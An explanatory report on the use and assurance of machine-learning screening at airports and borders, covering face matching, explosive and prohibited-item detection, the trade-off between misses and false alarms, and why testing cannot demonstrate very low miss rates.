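# Safety and assurance of AI in border control and aviation security

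## Where AI is used at checkpoints and borders, and what zero tolerance means

Border control and aviation security are the checks governments run on people and their belongings before they enter a country or board an aircraft. For decades officers did most of this work by eye, comparing a face with a passport photograph or looking for a pistol in an X-ray image. Software now does part of both jobs. Much of it uses machine learning, which means developers fit a program to many example images instead of writing rules for what a pistol or a matching pair of faces looks like. These programs make mistakes, and assurance means showing with evidence that the mistakes are, and remain, few enough for the intended use.

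The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for checkpoints at US airports, reported in September 2019 that it screened about 2.8 million people, 5.1 million carry-on bags and 1.4 million checked bags a day. These figures appear in *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Hardly any of those bags holds a bomb, but the authorities bought the scanners to find the rare bag that does.

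### From the document check to the border gate

When a traveller flies from an American airport to a European one, part of the checking happens before she leaves home. Congress gave TSA the job of comparing all airline passengers with the government's terrorist watchlists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*. That comparison uses details such as name and date of birth and involves no camera.

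At the checkpoint, an officer asks for a passenger's identity document. TSA's newer readers, called CAT-2 (second-generation Credential Authentication Technology), scan the document and take a live photograph of the passenger's face. According to Airports International's *TSA unveils new tech at Norfolk*, the unit holds a library of ID types, helps the officer spot signs of forgery, and confirms that the passenger has a ticket to fly that day. Face-matching software then checks whether the live photograph matches the one on the document. This is called one-to-one matching because it compares a face with a single claimed identity. The officer decides what to do next and, according to TSA (2024), can carry out further verification if needed. SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Rolls Out Facial Recognition at 84 Airports, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2025) reported that face matching was running at 84 US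 airports by May 2025 and that TSA planned to extend it to 400 over the next few years.

Meanwhile, her carry-on bag goes through an X-ray machine or a computed tomography scanner, which builds a three-dimensional image. Software can run two different searches on the image, one of which is for materials. For a given explosive, government laboratories work out a range of densities and effective atomic numbers (an average that reflects which elements a mixture contains), and developers write software that raises an alarm for anything within that range.

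Other software, called automated prohibited items detection (APID), looks for the shapes of guns, knives and other banned articles. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook for US airports, describes how this works in systems that screen airport workers' belongings. The program first turns the raw pixels into a usable image. It then picks out shapes that resemble objects of interest, separates them from the clutter around them, and classifies each as, say, a firearm or a blade. Each finding gets a confidence score. If the score is above the operating threshold, the system raises an alarm and sends the finding to a human reviewer. An officer has to confirm the item on the screen before anyone searches the bag.

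Her suitcase takes a separate route, usually through an explosive detection system (EDS), a scanner whose software raises an alarm when it finds suspected explosive material. Officers must resolve the alarm, if necessary with an explosives specialist and a chemical analysis device. Some procedures use alarm-only viewing, in which a screener sees only the images that the software has flagged, so a bag that sets off no alarm reaches the aircraft without anyone looking at its contents.

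At the departure gate, the airline may photograph her instead of scanning a boarding pass. The software searches for her face in a gallery of stored photographs, which is called one-to-many matching, and returns either an identity or no match. Aircraft boarding is an example of an automated use in which people seldom need to intervene, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US body that tests face recognition algorithms. Cameras elsewhere in a terminal can run the same kind of search against a watchlist and alert the authorities to a match.

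On arrival, an automated border gate takes a traveller's photograph and compares it with the one stored in their passport's chip. If the match score clears a threshold, the gate opens; otherwise an officer takes over. Officers therefore check the people the software refuses but seldom those it lets in. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began operating on 12 October 2025, records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the Union. Edvantis' *Deploying AI in Border Security*, a software vendor's overview, describes automated checks of this kind as replacing the manual passport stamp. In the podcast *Securing the Border*, Diane Sabatino, speaking as acting head of field operations at US Customs and Border Protection, divided air travellers into trusted, known and unknown. She wanted the trusted ones, who have already supplied data for vetting, to walk through quickly.

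### Two kinds of error, and why "false positive" changes meaning

A bag scanner's detection rate is the share of real threats it flags, its miss rate is the share of real threats it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags it flags. For face matching, NIST defines a false positive as matching photographs of two different people, and a false negative as failing to match two photographs of the same person.

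"Positive" here means only that the program has reported what it looks for, which is a threat for a bag scanner and a match for a face matcher. A match may be good or bad for the traveller.

| Use | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Bag screening | The software flags a harmless bag, and an officer checks it | A real threat goes through |
| One-to-one face matching | An impostor passes as the owner of the document | The real owner has to try again or see an officer |
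| Watchlist search | An innocent person matches someone on the list and faces questions | A person on the list walks past |
| Boarding by face | Someone without a ticket for the flight gets on | A ticketed passenger has to show documents |

The watchlist search and the boarding search are the same technical operation, and NIST measures false matches in both with the same statistic. The consequences of a false match depend on the list. A traveller who resembles someone on a watchlist may be wrongly treated as a suspect, while a stowaway (NIST's own example) who resembles a ticket holder may be allowed to board. NIST also records "false alarm rate" as another name for the statistic, which suits the watchlist better than the boarding gate, where a false match lets the wrong person through without raising an alarm.

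In reporting NIST's results on one-to-one false match rates, Holden and colleagues define a false positive as a non-threat wrongly identified as a threat. NIST (2019) defines it as the incorrect association of two subjects, which in a one-to-one check could let an impostor in. An airport manager who followed the guidebook's definition would read a high false match rate as a nuisance for passengers, when it means that impostors are more likely to get through. "False match" and "false non-match" are safer terms for face recognition, because they name the error without implying who it harms.

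The operating threshold links the two errors. If an operator lowers it, a bag scanner catches more threats but stops more harmless bags, and a border gate turns away fewer genuine travellers but admits more impostors. NIST observes that operators usually set the threshold to meet a target for false positives, either for security or to limit how many cases go to human reviewers. It also warns against reading the scores as probabilities. Developers choose their own scales, so a threshold that suits one algorithm may be meaningless for another, or even for the next version of the same one.

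### Security against attack, safety against accident

Aviation has a long tradition of engineering against failure, but it mostly concerns safety, the prevention of accidents. Checkpoints belong to security, the prevention of deliberate attack, so the same methods may not carry over directly. For example, a report for the FAA, the US aviation safety regulator, on how to assure machine learning in a runway alignment system concerns safety. Bad weather can cause such a system to fail, but an attacker can study a checkpoint system before trying to defeat it.

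In *A Systems-Theoretic Security Model for Large Scale, Complex Systems*, a thesis on US air transport, Laracy (2007) argued that classical security models borrow assumptions from reliability theory that do not apply to security threats. The history of explosives gives his argument some support, because attackers have changed what they use. According to GAO, homemade explosives replaced military and conventional ones as terrorists' preferred tool from the early 2000s. Their ingredients are often ordinary commercial products, and scanners have trouble telling these explosives from the gels and liquids that people normally pack. In March 2017, US intelligence agencies confirmed that terrorist organisations could hide explosives in laptops.

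An average detection rate can therefore mislead. Suppose a scanner is tested on 100 items, five each of twenty types, and finds every item of nineteen types but none of the twentieth. Its detection rate of 95 percent would fairly describe the protection it gives if threats arrived at random, in the same mix as the test. But it gives no protection against someone who has learned that it misses the twentieth type. Safety methods are still useful, since a scanner with a worn-out part will miss a bomb whether or not anyone planned to exploit the fault, but they cover only failures that nobody is trying to cause.

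### What "zero tolerance" can mean

Officials often describe this work in absolute terms. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives during the 115th Congress (2017 to 2019), one speaker said that America's enemies need to be right only once, "while we have to be right 100 percent". The phrase "zero-tolerance failure environment" is similarly absolute, but no law or technical standard appears to define it. It is best read as describing an attitude, and people who share that attitude may still mean quite different things by the phrase.

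They may mean that nobody leaves a known failure uncorrected. This is a rule about conduct that an organisation could in principle keep, but it needs a deadline to have any force. For the detection standards that GAO reviewed, TSA took two to seven years to get from a standard to equipment in airports. For part of that time, officials may well know of a material that the machines in use cannot reliably detect, so "zero tolerance" in this sense would also need a rule for what they do in the meantime.

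Or they may mean that no number of destroyed aircraft is acceptable, and probably no regulator would disagree. Someone can sincerely hold this view and still buy scanners that sometimes miss threats, on the grounds that several imperfect layers of security protect better than one. The value is sound, but an engineer cannot derive a target miss rate from it.

US regulators do not write their requirements for screening equipment as a literal error rate of zero. According to GAO, the detection standards set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. For explosives, they also set the smallest mass that the equipment must be able to find. The government classifies the figures, so outsiders cannot know how close the required detection rate is to 100 percent. But the use of a maximum false alarm rate suggests that regulators expect the equipment to make some errors.

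A system can easily avoid all errors of one kind if errors of the other kind don't matter. A border gate that never opens admits no impostors. A scanner that raises an alarm for every bag misses no bombs, but officers must then search five million bags by hand and may miss some bombs as they tire. In the limiting case for face recognition, according to NIST, a threshold strict enough to push false matches towards zero pushes false non-matches towards 100 percent.

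Where US law does use an absolute number, it refers to coverage. The aviation security statute, in FedLexGraph's unofficial copy, *Chapter 449*, calls for a system to screen 100 percent of the cargo on passenger aircraft. Every parcel must go through some form of screening, but the 100 percent figure does not indicate how often the screening finds what it looks for.

### How these settings differ from an ordinary deployment

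If a bag scanner misses an explosive, an aircraft and everyone on board may be lost, and no number of correct decisions on other bags makes up for that. Errors matter much less in the machine learning most people encounter, such as online shops' recommenders, which suggest products based on past purchases. These make errors constantly, but a poor suggestion costs the shop a sale at worst.

The shop also learns quickly how well its recommender works, because every purchase and every ignored suggestion is evidence. An airport may run for years without a single real bomb from which to estimate its miss rate, but it sees false alarms immediately and often. If one carry-on bag in a hundred set off a false alarm (an invented figure, as the real ones are secret), US checkpoints would have had 51,000 false alarms on an average day in 2019. Staff and passengers would notice them every day and put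 steady pressure on the airport to raise the alarm threshold, while the resulting rise in the miss rate would go unnoticed.

Shops also face opponents, such as sellers who post fake reviews to raise their goods' ranking. But a seller must game the recommender many times to profit, so the shop can see the pattern build up. An attacker at an airport may need to succeed only once, and may prepare for months without touching the system.

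That is also the usual argument for secrecy, since a published list of what a scanner misses would show attackers what they could smuggle past it. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking the official claims. The degree of secrecy varies by technology. NIST publishes error rates for named face recognition algorithms, broken down by sex and region of birth, although it tests the algorithms that developers submit and not the commercial products. Much less is public about bag screening, where no comparable source gives detection rates for each scanner.

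Travellers have much less choice about checkpoint screening than shoppers have about recommendations, which shoppers can ignore or avoid by going elsewhere. At US document checks, a traveller may decline the photograph, and TSA promises that she can do so "without recourse", in a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Can you decline to have your photo taken at a TSA checkpoint?* She must still prove her identity to an officer in some other way. If she accepts, she has to rely on what TSA tells her about the photograph. TSA said in 2024 that CAT-2 photographs are never stored, but its *Digital ID* page makes an exception for periodic testing, when TSA and its parent department may keep passenger data for up to 24 months, with signs at the checkpoint and a chance to opt out. She has no such choice about the bag scan, because she cannot take a bag on the aircraft if she refuses to have it screened.

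## How an error limit is set when threats are rare

US regulators keep secret the detection rates they require of bag scanners, but the reasoning for choosing such a rate is public. Anyone setting one has to weigh the harm from a missed threat against the burden of a false alarm, taking into account the base rate, which is how often a real threat occurs among everything screened. The base rate is the main difficulty at airports because it is extremely low and nobody knows it precisely.

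### From a score to an alarm

A detector reduces a bag to a few measurements and raises an alarm when they cross a limit. According to *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009), an object in hold baggage whose density matches a known explosive sets off the scanner's alarm only if it is also heavy enough. The scanner cannot identify what an object is made of chemically, so a harmless object with the density of an explosive can set off a false alarm. Martz and Crawford's chart of this overlap includes ordinary goods such as food, cosmetics and plastics.

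Engineers can catch more explosives by widening the range of suspect densities or lowering the minimum mass. They sometimes have to do both because the images are imperfect. In a large, cluttered bag, scattered X-rays distort the measured density, and the software may split one object into several pieces, each below the mass limit. Looser limits allow for these errors, but the software then flags more harmless objects too. Where a program gives each finding a single confidence score, lowering the operating threshold also catches more explosives and flags more harmless objects.

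### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. A scanner that never raises an alarm is at the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero, and one that flags everything is at the top right, where both are 100 percent. A useful detector's curve bows upwards between those corners. If the scores carried no information, the curve would be a straight diagonal, and officers could do as well by picking bags at random.

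As detection approaches 100 percent, each further percentage point brings a larger increase in false alarms. Suppose that a hypothetical scanner's scores for harmless bags and for threats each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that at one threshold it detects 95 percent of threats with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Changing the threshold to detect 99 percent of threats raises the false alarm rate to about 17 percent, and detecting 99.9 percent raises it to 42 percent. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 percent lowers detection to 83 percent.

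Changing the threshold reduces one type of error, misses or false alarms, but increases the other. Developers can reduce both with cleaner images, better software or an extra measurement. Dual-energy scanners, for example, X-ray a bag with two different spectra to estimate atomic number as well as density. According to Martz and Crawford, the second measurement may separate some threats from harmless objects of the same density.

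Public announcements seldom make clear whether the software has improved or only its alarm threshold has changed. TSA's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) mentions improved algorithms on body scanners "that lessen the need for pat downs". Better software would have that effect, but so would a higher threshold on the old software, which would also miss more threats. The announcement gives no detection rates, so a reader cannot tell which change occurred.

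### The cost rule

Suppose a bag receives the score s. Write p for the base rate, C_miss for the cost of a missed threat and C_false for the cost of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio L(s) is how many times more often threats produce that score than harmless bags do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this particular bag holds a threat are

P(threat | s) / P(harmless | s) = L(s) × p / (1 − p)

If officers let the bag go, the expected cost is P(threat | s) × C_miss. If they stop it, the expected cost is P(harmless | s) × C_false. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

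P(threat | s) × C_miss > P(harmless | s) × C_false

Dividing through and substituting the odds gives the rule:

L(s) > (C_false / C_miss) × ((1 − p) / p)

If one bag in a million holds a threat, the last factor is almost a million. If a miss were only a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, officers should stop a bag only if its score was at least a thousand times more typical of threats than of harmless bags. If a miss were a million times as bad, they should stop any bag whose score was even slightly more typical of a threat. The derivation assumes that a correct alarm does no harm and that officers always find the threat after an alarm. If they sometimes overlook it, an alarm is worth less than the derivation assumes.

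The likelihood ratio at a given score is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. The curve is steepest at the bottom left, where alarms are few, so a low base rate moves the best threshold towards fewer alarms, while severe harm from a missed threat moves it towards more. At airports, threats are extremely rare and a miss can be extremely harmful, so the best threshold is hard to judge by intuition.

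Treating the cost of a miss as infinite, as the language of zero tolerance seems to imply, gives officials no way to choose between two thresholds or two machines. The right-hand side of the rule falls to zero, so every bag whose score a threat could conceivably produce must raise an alarm, which in practice means every bag. Even if staff opened them all, hand searches also miss things, and any remaining chance of a miss keeps the expected cost infinite. A scanner that missed half of all bombs would then rate no worse than one that missed one in a thousand, and only cancelling the flights would reduce the expected cost.

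US requirements limit error rates without specifying a cost. Besides the cap on false alarms, they included two minimum detection rates in 2009, according to Martz and Crawford. A checked-bag scanner had to exceed one rate for every category of explosive and a higher rate for the average across categories. The minimum for each category offers some protection against an attacker who looks for gaps, since a scanner that could not detect one category would fail however well it detected the others. A gap within a category could still go unnoticed. GAO reported that by 2016 TSA had ranked over 300 explosive materials as the most likely to be used in an attack.

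A cap on false alarms and the cost rule both lead to a threshold on the likelihood ratio. For any fixed false alarm rate, flagging the bags with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest detection rate that the measurements allow, a result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Officials who set a cap only have to decide how many false alarms to accept, while officials who use the cost rule must also justify that number by weighing the costs of false alarms against those of missed threats.

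### An illustrative calculation

TSA screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to testimony to Congress by the official then performing the administrator's duties (McNeill, 2026, *Oversight Hearing*). That is about 5.75 million a day, up from 5.1 million in September 2019.

Suppose, for illustration, that one bag in a million holds a threat, and that the scanners detect 95 percent of threats and raise false alarms on 5 percent of harmless bags. On an average day, travellers would bring between five and six threats to the checkpoints. The scanners would flag about 5.5 of them, along with roughly 288,000 harmless bags, so officers would find one real threat in about 52,600 alarms. At the 2019 volume, there would be 4.8 true alarms and 255,000 false ones a day, but the ratio would be the same because it does not depend on the number of bags.

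In this example, about 0.002 percent of alarms are real, though someone who hears "95 percent detection" may well assume that 95 percent are. For half of all alarms to be real, either one bag in twenty would have to hold a threat, or the scanners would have to flag fewer than one harmless bag in a million.

One threat in a million is also far too high a base rate for bombs. It would mean 2,100 bombs a year at US checkpoints, and the scanners would miss about 105 of them. If there were one bomb a year, the same equipment would produce around 110 million alarms for each bomb it caught.

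Guns are much more common, and officials count the ones they find. TSA (2025) reported 6,678 firearms at checkpoints in 2024, slightly down from 6,737 in 2023, and about 94 percent of them were loaded. TSA counted 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2024, so officers found 3.2 guns per million bags, or about 18 a day. If software searching for guns flagged 5 percent of harmless bags, it would raise 105 million false alarms a year, and officers would find one gun in about 15,700 alarms. That is more than three times the rate in the first example, but an officer would hardly notice the difference.

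Checkpoints found 6,678 guns in 2024, but this published count alone can't be used to work out how many they missed. About 350 guns got through if the checkpoints caught 95 percent of them, and 6,678 got through if they caught half.

Actual false alarm rates may be lower than the 5 percent in these examples, but the imbalance is not just a result of the invented figures. Engineers take it so much for granted that they often call the probability of any alarm the probability of a false alarm, according to Martz and Crawford.

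### What false alarms cost

An officer can clear some checked-bag alarms from the image alone, but other bags go to an inspection room, where staff open them or test them for traces of explosive. One false alarm might take twenty seconds to dismiss and another might need a ten-minute search, so C_false is an average over both kinds. If clearing an alarm took two minutes on average (another invented figure), the 288,000 false alarms in the example would take about 9,600 hours a day, or the full eight-hour shifts of 1,200 officers.

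Queues can grow suddenly once alarms arrive faster than staff can clear them. The 2009 specification required checked-bag scanners to handle at least 450 bags an hour. At that speed, a false alarm rate of 5 percent produces an alarm every 2 minutes 40 seconds. One officer who needs two minutes per alarm can keep up, but has little slack when several arrive together. At 10 percent, an alarm comes every 80 seconds, and bags pile up until the airport adds an officer or slows the belt.

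Some bags reach the inspection room without counting towards this rate. If the X-rays cannot penetrate part of a bag, the scanner reports a "shield alarm" and the bag goes straight to a hand search. Martz and Crawford found no limit on shield alarms in the specification, so a scanner could meet its false alarm limit and still create more work than you would expect from that limit.

More false alarms at a passenger checkpoint would lengthen waits, much as staff absences do. In a warning to Congress about absences during a government shutdown, McNeill said that longer waits cause missed and delayed flights, with effects across the economy. A long queue also gathers a crowd of unscreened people in front of the checkpoint.

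The effect on attention is harder to estimate. In the first example, an officer who cleared one alarm every two minutes, eight hours a day, would encounter a real threat about once every 220 working days. That officer would reasonably expect the next alarm to be false and may therefore search less carefully. As a result, the checkpoint as a whole can find fewer threats even though the scanner, by raising more alarms, detects more of them.

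False alarms also fall unevenly on travellers. They depend on what is in the bag, so someone who always travels with the same medical equipment may be searched every time, while most people never are. If false alarms were random, a 5 percent rate would mean that everyone was stopped on about one flight in twenty. According to VICE's *The 9 Craziest Items TSA Confiscated in 2025, Including 14 Rocket Grenades*, officers at Newark mistook a child's toy switchboard, with its wires and buttons, for a homemade bomb in 2025, and police responded. A family that often flew with such a toy could go through this more than once. The cost rule uses a single average, so it treats twenty people stopped once each the same as one person stopped twenty times.

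### Whether a catastrophe can have a price

The cost rule works only if somebody says how much worse a missed bomb is than a false alarm. People disagree about whether anyone should try, but some of the demand for such calculations comes from within government. When TSA told airports to screen their workers and buy explosive detection equipment for the purpose, House appropriators complained that it had done so "without conducting a thorough cost-benefit analysis or risk assessment". The complaint appears in *FY26 DHS Appropriations Report Released, More Good News for Airports*, a bulletin from AAAE, an association of airport executives whose members had an interest in publicising it. GAO had earlier found that TSA could not fully explain how its risk analyses had influenced which airports received new equipment first.

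An analyst can do a cost-benefit analysis without first estimating how often attacks happen, by working out how many attacks a measure must prevent to pay for itself and then asking whether that number is believable. Suppose a new procedure adds one minute to each passenger's wait. For the 906.7 million passengers of 2025, this comes to about 15 million hours. If an hour is worth $30 and the loss of an aircraft costs $5 billion (both invented figures), the delay costs about $450 million a year, and the procedure has to prevent one such loss every eleven years. People can then debate whether the procedure would do that.

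Every threshold implies a price, which is the stronger argument for naming one. The table uses the cost rule in reverse to work out the price implied by each threshold for the invented scanner described earlier, with one threat per million bags and 5.75 million bags a day.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Number of false alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.1% | 5,750 | 8,600 |
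| 83% | 1% | 57,500 | 106,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 288,000 | 1 million |
| 99% | 17% | 965,000 | 9.4 million |
| 99.9% | 42% | 2.4 million | 116 million |

An official who believed in that base rate and chose 95 percent detection would be acting as if one miss were as bad as a million false alarms. If each false alarm costs $10, that puts the cost of a miss at $10 million, which is far too little for an aircraft full of people. The official may never have thought about a price, but the threshold implies one, and nobody has had the chance to object to it.

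But sceptics can point out that the threshold depends heavily on the base rate of threats, which nobody knows. Suppose that, with the same scanner, a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $5 billion. If there are ten bombs a year among 2.1 billion bags, the rule gives a threshold that detects 97 percent of threats and flags 8 percent of harmless bags. If there is one bomb every ten years, the threshold detects 69 percent of threats and flags 0.3 percent of harmless bags. Attacks are too rare for the historical record to show which threshold is right.

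Screening also affects the base rate. If an airport adopted the 69 percent threshold because attacks were rare, and attackers found out, attacks might become more common. Scanners that have never caught a bomb may be part of the reason attacks are rare now. An analyst can count deterred attacks as a benefit but can't observe them directly, so any estimate of their number will rest on judgement.

The size of the loss is also disputable. The attacks of September 2001 led to a new federal agency and rebuilt airport screening, and an analyst must decide whether to attribute such costs to the attack or to the government's response. Including them all makes the loss so large that almost any measure passes the analysis, while excluding them all ignores much of what another attack would probably cause.

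These objections weaken some uses of cost-benefit analysis more than others. When officials compare two scanners meant for the same threat, the unknown base rate and the unknown loss affect both equally. Officials can then compare how much extra detection each scanner provides for the money and delay, even if nobody agrees on the monetary value of an aircraft. Setting a single scanner's threshold is much harder because the unknowns do not cancel out. A fixed minimum detection rate is then a reasonable substitute, provided officials work out the monetary value it implies for an aircraft and check that they can defend it.

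Even if all the numbers were known, one could still object on moral grounds that the state owes its citizens protection from murder and may not trade it for shorter queues. Governments do, however, weigh small changes in risk against money when they build roads or fund hospitals, without putting a price on any particular person's life. The moral objection is stronger when applied to adding up harms across travellers. A threshold can minimise total harm by sending the same few travellers to be searched on every trip while everyone else walks through. A cap on the average false alarm rate would not protect those travellers, who would need a separate limit on how often the system may stop the same person without finding anything.

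## What testing can prove, and what an assurance case adds

A minimum detection rate is useful only if someone can check that a scanner meets it. The natural check is to hide test threats in bags, run the bags through the scanner and count the misses. How much this proves depends on the number of trials and, even more, on how closely the test threats resemble the ones an attacker would bring.

### What a run without a miss proves

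Suppose a scanner misses a share p of threats, so that it finds any one of them with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another, the probability that it finds all n threats in a test is

(1 − p)^n

A scanner with a high miss rate will seldom get through a long test without a miss, so a clean run is evidence that the miss rate is low. Testers commonly rule out any miss rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is the value of p for which

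(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate after n trials with no misses. The table gives the number of trials calculated without the approximation.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
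| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The 95 percent means that a scanner with a miss rate of 1 percent or more would pass the 299-trial test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a scanner that passed has a miss rate below 1 percent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred to ask what an observer should believe after the test. They calculated that, if the observer starts with no opinion, a system that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of failing within another period of the same length. By similar reasoning, a scanner that has found 299 threats out of 299 has roughly an even chance of missing at least one of the next 300.

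Requiring a test with no misses also fails many good scanners. A scanner with a true miss rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. Testers can accept a few misses if they run a longer test. Allowing up to four misses in 181 trials rules out a miss rate of 5 percent as firmly as allowing none in 59, and the scanner with a 1 percent miss rate then passes 96 percent of the time.

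The bound also holds only if testers report every attempt. A scanner with a 5 percent miss rate has a more than 50 percent chance of passing the 59-trial test at least once in fourteen attempts, so a single certificate is weak evidence if the manufacturer can withhold the failed attempts.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Aircraft safety regulators want much lower failure rates than these. For airliners, the most quoted figure is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this too strict, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

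In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours. Running ten copies day and night would take about 114,000 years to produce the first failure, and running 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

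Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating. Each repair to a program tends to lower its failure rate, so they can fit a curve to the improvements and predict the rate after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after its first repair to 0.08 percent after its sixth. According to the curve, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

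Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, the versions vote on every output, and each version errs once in a million inputs. If the errors were independent, two versions would err together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and shared errors were far more common than they would have been if the errors were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

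Several imperfect layers of screening protect better than one only if each catches some threats that the others miss. Suppose software misses 5 percent of threats and an officer viewing the same images misses 20 percent (both invented figures). If their misses were independent, only 1 percent of threats would pass both. If the officer missed everything the software missed, 5 percent would pass, and the second layer would add nothing. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires testing the layers together, because multiplying miss rates from separate tests assumes that the misses are independent.

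It is much easier to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing a bag scanner than by testing a flight computer. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can do this for a system that seldom receives an input in service, provided they can run the tests far faster than real time. At 450 bags an hour, three million test bags would take about nine months of continuous running, which is expensive but not unreasonable. Testers could finish sooner by feeding stored images straight to the software.

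In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their argument and denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the equipment that feeds in the test cases and the method of marking the answers can be trusted. In bag screening, the equivalent doubt is whether the software responds to a simulated image of a bomb as it would to a real one.

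Therefore, ordinary testing can easily include enough trials to show a miss rate of a few percent. Showing a miss rate of one in a million would take three million meaningfully different threats, which nobody can assemble.

### Test bags that resemble one another

If a laboratory packs each of 30 test articles into ten different bags and the software detects all 300, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 percent, provided the trials are independent. But if detection depends almost entirely on the article, so that the software finds a given one every time or never, the laboratory has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5 percent. If the clutter around the article matters more, the bound is closer to 1 percent. The score is the same in either case, so an analyst needs to know how the laboratory built the test to tell which bound applies.

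Repeating a test exactly adds even less. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained model that no longer learns always gives the same response to the same input. Running one stored image through the software a thousand times therefore counts as a single trial.

The number of trials needed rises quickly with the variety of threats. TSA's 2016 ranking contained more than 300 explosive materials, and showing a miss rate below 1 percent for each one separately would take about 90,000 trials without a miss. Varying the mass or shape of the explosive, or the contents of the bag, would take even more. Laboratories therefore have to group materials and assume that those in each group behave alike, but test results cannot justify that assumption for a material the laboratory never tested.

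Littlewood and Strigini add that a reliability figure describes a product in one environment, and they knew of no method for converting it into a figure for another. A scanner that performs well on business travellers' light bags may do worse at an airport where people pack ski boots.

An airport can collect thousands of fairly independent trials for false alarms in a day, because different people packed the bags for different trips. The evidence is therefore stronger for false alarms than for missed threats, which matter more.

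### An opponent who chooses the threat

Even a large and varied test gives an average over whatever threats the laboratory included. Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model in a way that makes this plain:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of 1(x) × P(x)

P(x) is how often input x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The software determines 1(x) but not P(x), which depends on conditions in the world. If P(x) changes, the same software can have a different failure probability.

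An attacker who knows of a single input that the software gets wrong can present it deliberately, making P(x) equal to 1 for that input, whereas fog does not become more common because a landing system copes badly with it. A fixed model always gives the same response to the same input, so the failure probability for that attack is 100 percent and stays there until the developers change the software.

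Testers can bound the miss rate for each type of threat separately, but this takes many more trials. Suppose they run 300 trials, 15 for each of twenty types, and record no misses. If all types are equally common, the average miss rate is below 1 percent, but the 15 trials for any single type only rule out a miss rate above 18 percent. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent for every type takes 5,980 trials, again with no misses. The test gives no bound for a type that the laboratory did not think of.

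An attacker with no inside knowledge would face something closer to the system's average performance, while one with perfect knowledge would face its worst-case performance. Real attackers fall somewhere between. Secrecy is meant to keep them close to having no inside knowledge, but a test cannot measure how well the secret has been kept.

Published research has found X-ray detectors vulnerable to deliberate evasion, a weakness that ordinary robustness testing may not reveal. For example, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose a certification scheme and try it on software that identifies military vehicles from the air. They test the software against blur, noise and partly hidden objects but leave out adversarial scenarios, although the crew of a military vehicle has good reason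 to avoid being identified.

Dividing work within an organisation can produce the same gap. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, describes a security team that looks only for familiar software flaws and a safety board that looks only at mechanical reliability. Each could approve a robot that an opponent can mislead with a manipulated input, because neither was assigned to check for that weakness.

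### What aviation safety adds to testing

Aircraft engineers cannot show by testing that a system will fail only once in a billion hours, so they also rely on other evidence. Safety analysts first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, and grade the consequence by severity. Pai explains that the grade sets two separate requirements. One is a limit on how often the failure may occur, which for a minor failure is once in a thousand flight hours. The other is a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must specify, review and check their work. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A for the most critical software to E for software with no effect on safety.

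Engineers apply the numerical limits to hardware but rely on the level of rigour for software. Littlewood and Strigini objected to this in the early 1990s. Aircraft makers had to achieve a very low failure probability, but nobody could prove that they had, so the authorities accepted evidence of good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence fell far short of the assurance needed. They proposed designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need ultra-reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry took this approach. They did not allow safety-critical software to be credited with a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands, however well it was built, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

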